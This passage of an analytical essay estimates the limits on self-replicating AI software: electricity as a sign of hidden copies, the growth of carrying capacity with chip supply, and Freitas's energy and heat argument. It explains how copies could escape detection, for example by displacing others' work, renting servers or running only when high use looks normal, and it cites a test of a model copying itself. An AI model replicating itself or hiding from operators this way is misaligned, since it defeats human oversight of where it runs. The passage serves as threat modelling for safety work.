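Local power shortages therefore limit the construction of new data centres, and so the growth of K, but do little to slow copying into existing ones. Chips already running there have adequate power and cooling, which copies can use when they take over the chips.

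### Electricity as a sign of hidden copies

A computer that should be idle but draws a lot of power is suspicious. If a small copy ran on a home graphics card that drew 300 watts around the clock, it would use 7.2 kilowatt-hours a day, a quarter of what an average American household uses. The owner might well notice the increase on a bill. In a data centre, an operator who meters each rack can compare its power use with the work that customers have booked.

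Power readings are little help if the chips would have been busy anyway. A copy that displaces someone else's work barely changes the reading, so the sign to look for is the missing work. The readings also don't help if the replicator rents the server, because a rented server is expected to use power. A copy could also run only when high use looks normal, like the cryptocurrency miner that Microsoft described, but it would then work more slowly.

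National and global electricity statistics are too coarse to reveal a small population of copies. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. The rise to 485 in 2025 added an average of 8 GW. A population running on 0.1% of the world's AI chips would draw 60 MW, less than three days' worth of that growth. Even 5% of the chips, drawing 3 GW, would be within the uncertainty of the estimates, since multiplying chip power by 2.5 instead of 2 adds 12 GW to the total for 40 million H100-equivalents.

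Cooling equipment would reveal a secret data centre, because it must release heat outdoors and is large enough for Epoch AI to outline on satellite images. But self-copying software spread thinly across thousands of existing buildings would not change how any of them looks from above.

### How efficiently small models use power

Small models can do more with each watt than they used to. Clark's *Import AI 435* summarises a study from Stanford University and Together AI that tested models on about a million queries. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years because both models and chips improved. Models that run on a personal computer could accurately answer 88.7% of the queries, up from 23% in 2023.

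Across the Qwen model sizes compared, the B200, a data-centre chip, achieved 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as the M4 Max, a chip in Apple's computers. Self-copying software on home machines would lose some efficiency, but the loss is small compared with the advantage of unmonitored hosts.

Each query was a single question with a single answer. Breaking into a server and installing a model takes hundreds of steps, and an error in one can ruin the rest, so a model that answers 88.7% of simple queries might fail at nearly every long task. The study is therefore weak evidence that small models could replicate, though it is good evidence that they need few resources to run.

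### Why the carrying capacity keeps rising

The AI computing power added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Capacity for running agents has grown faster than raw computing power, by 4.6-fold in the year Li studied, because newer chips also have better memory and connections. Epoch AI estimates that the total speed at which AI chips can read their memory, often the bottleneck when a model writes text, grows 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year.

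Models of a given ability also need fewer resources over time. The electricity used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to an IEA report described by Enlit. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Neither figure can go directly into the formula for K, which depends on memory. A better clue to memory needs is that Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in Palisade's test at least as successfully as an earlier model with 4.5 times as many parameters.

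Suppose that the memory needed for a given skill halves every year while the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold. K then grows

2.6 × 2 = 5.2-fold

a year and doubles about every five months. The 200 million small copies of late 2026 would become about a billion equally skilled ones a year later.

A replicator that doubles in hours or days would reach this growing limit almost as quickly as it would reach a fixed one, but a slow replicator might never reach it. In the earlier example of rented servers, copies that earned 10% more than their rent doubled every seven to ten months. Their numbers would grow more slowly than K, so their share of the world's capacity would shrink.

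Computing power can't keep growing 2.6-fold a year for long without much more electricity or far more efficient chips. Five years of that growth would multiply it by about 119. The IEA expects data-centre electricity consumption to reach 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, and in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* it expects consumption by AI-focused data centres to triple. Supporting five years of growth with three times the electricity would require chips that do about 40 times as much work per watt. The B200 does only about 1.5 times as much work per watt as the H100.

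Ostrovsky calculates that American AI data centres alone could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if the current trend continues. The IEA forecasts an average of 108 GW for all the world's data centres, so either the growth in chips will slow or that forecast is too low. Cost also limits growth, since spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

### Freitas's argument about energy and heat

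Robert Freitas studied similar limits for physical replicators. In 2004, he and Merkle listed conditions for exponential growth. Two of them, abundant inputs and unrestricted disposal of outputs, apply to energy as well as to materials.

Getting rid of energy becomes harder as copying speeds up. A physical machine has to collect material and shape it into parts, and nearly all the energy this takes ends up as heat. If building one machine releases an amount of heat E and a population of N machines doubles every T hours, construction gives off heat at a rate of about

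0.69 × N × E / T

For a population of a given size, halving the doubling time doubles the heat produced, so fast physical replicators would either overheat or be easy to detect.

Software avoids most of this because copying it takes little energy. In Palisade's test, Qwen3.6-27B ran on an A100, which draws about 1 kilowatt including cooling and other equipment. At one attempt an hour and a success rate of one in three, each new copy took about 3 kilowatt-hours, as much as the model uses in three hours of ordinary running. A chip also cannot draw more than its rated power, however fast the copies multiply. The number of chips therefore limits total heat to about 60 GW for the whole stock, and the chips already have cooling systems to remove it.

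Every running copy needs a continuous supply of power. Cutting the power stops it, though a copy saved on disk can start again when the power returns. Cooling also limits how densely chips can be packed, and therefore how many copies can run in one building.

The greatest difference is in the supply of material. Freitas and Merkle consider a lunar factory that can use only material found on the Moon, where the replicators use up their raw material as they grow. A language model replicator doesn't consume silicon or build chips. People build the chips for their own reasons, so the replicator's K can rise fivefold in a year without the replicator doing anything, or stop rising if investors lose interest. The replicator can influence construction only indirectly, for example by renting servers, which gives companies a reason to buy more. If software ever ran the mines, chip factories and power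 stations itself, Freitas's limits on material, energy and heat would apply to it in full.
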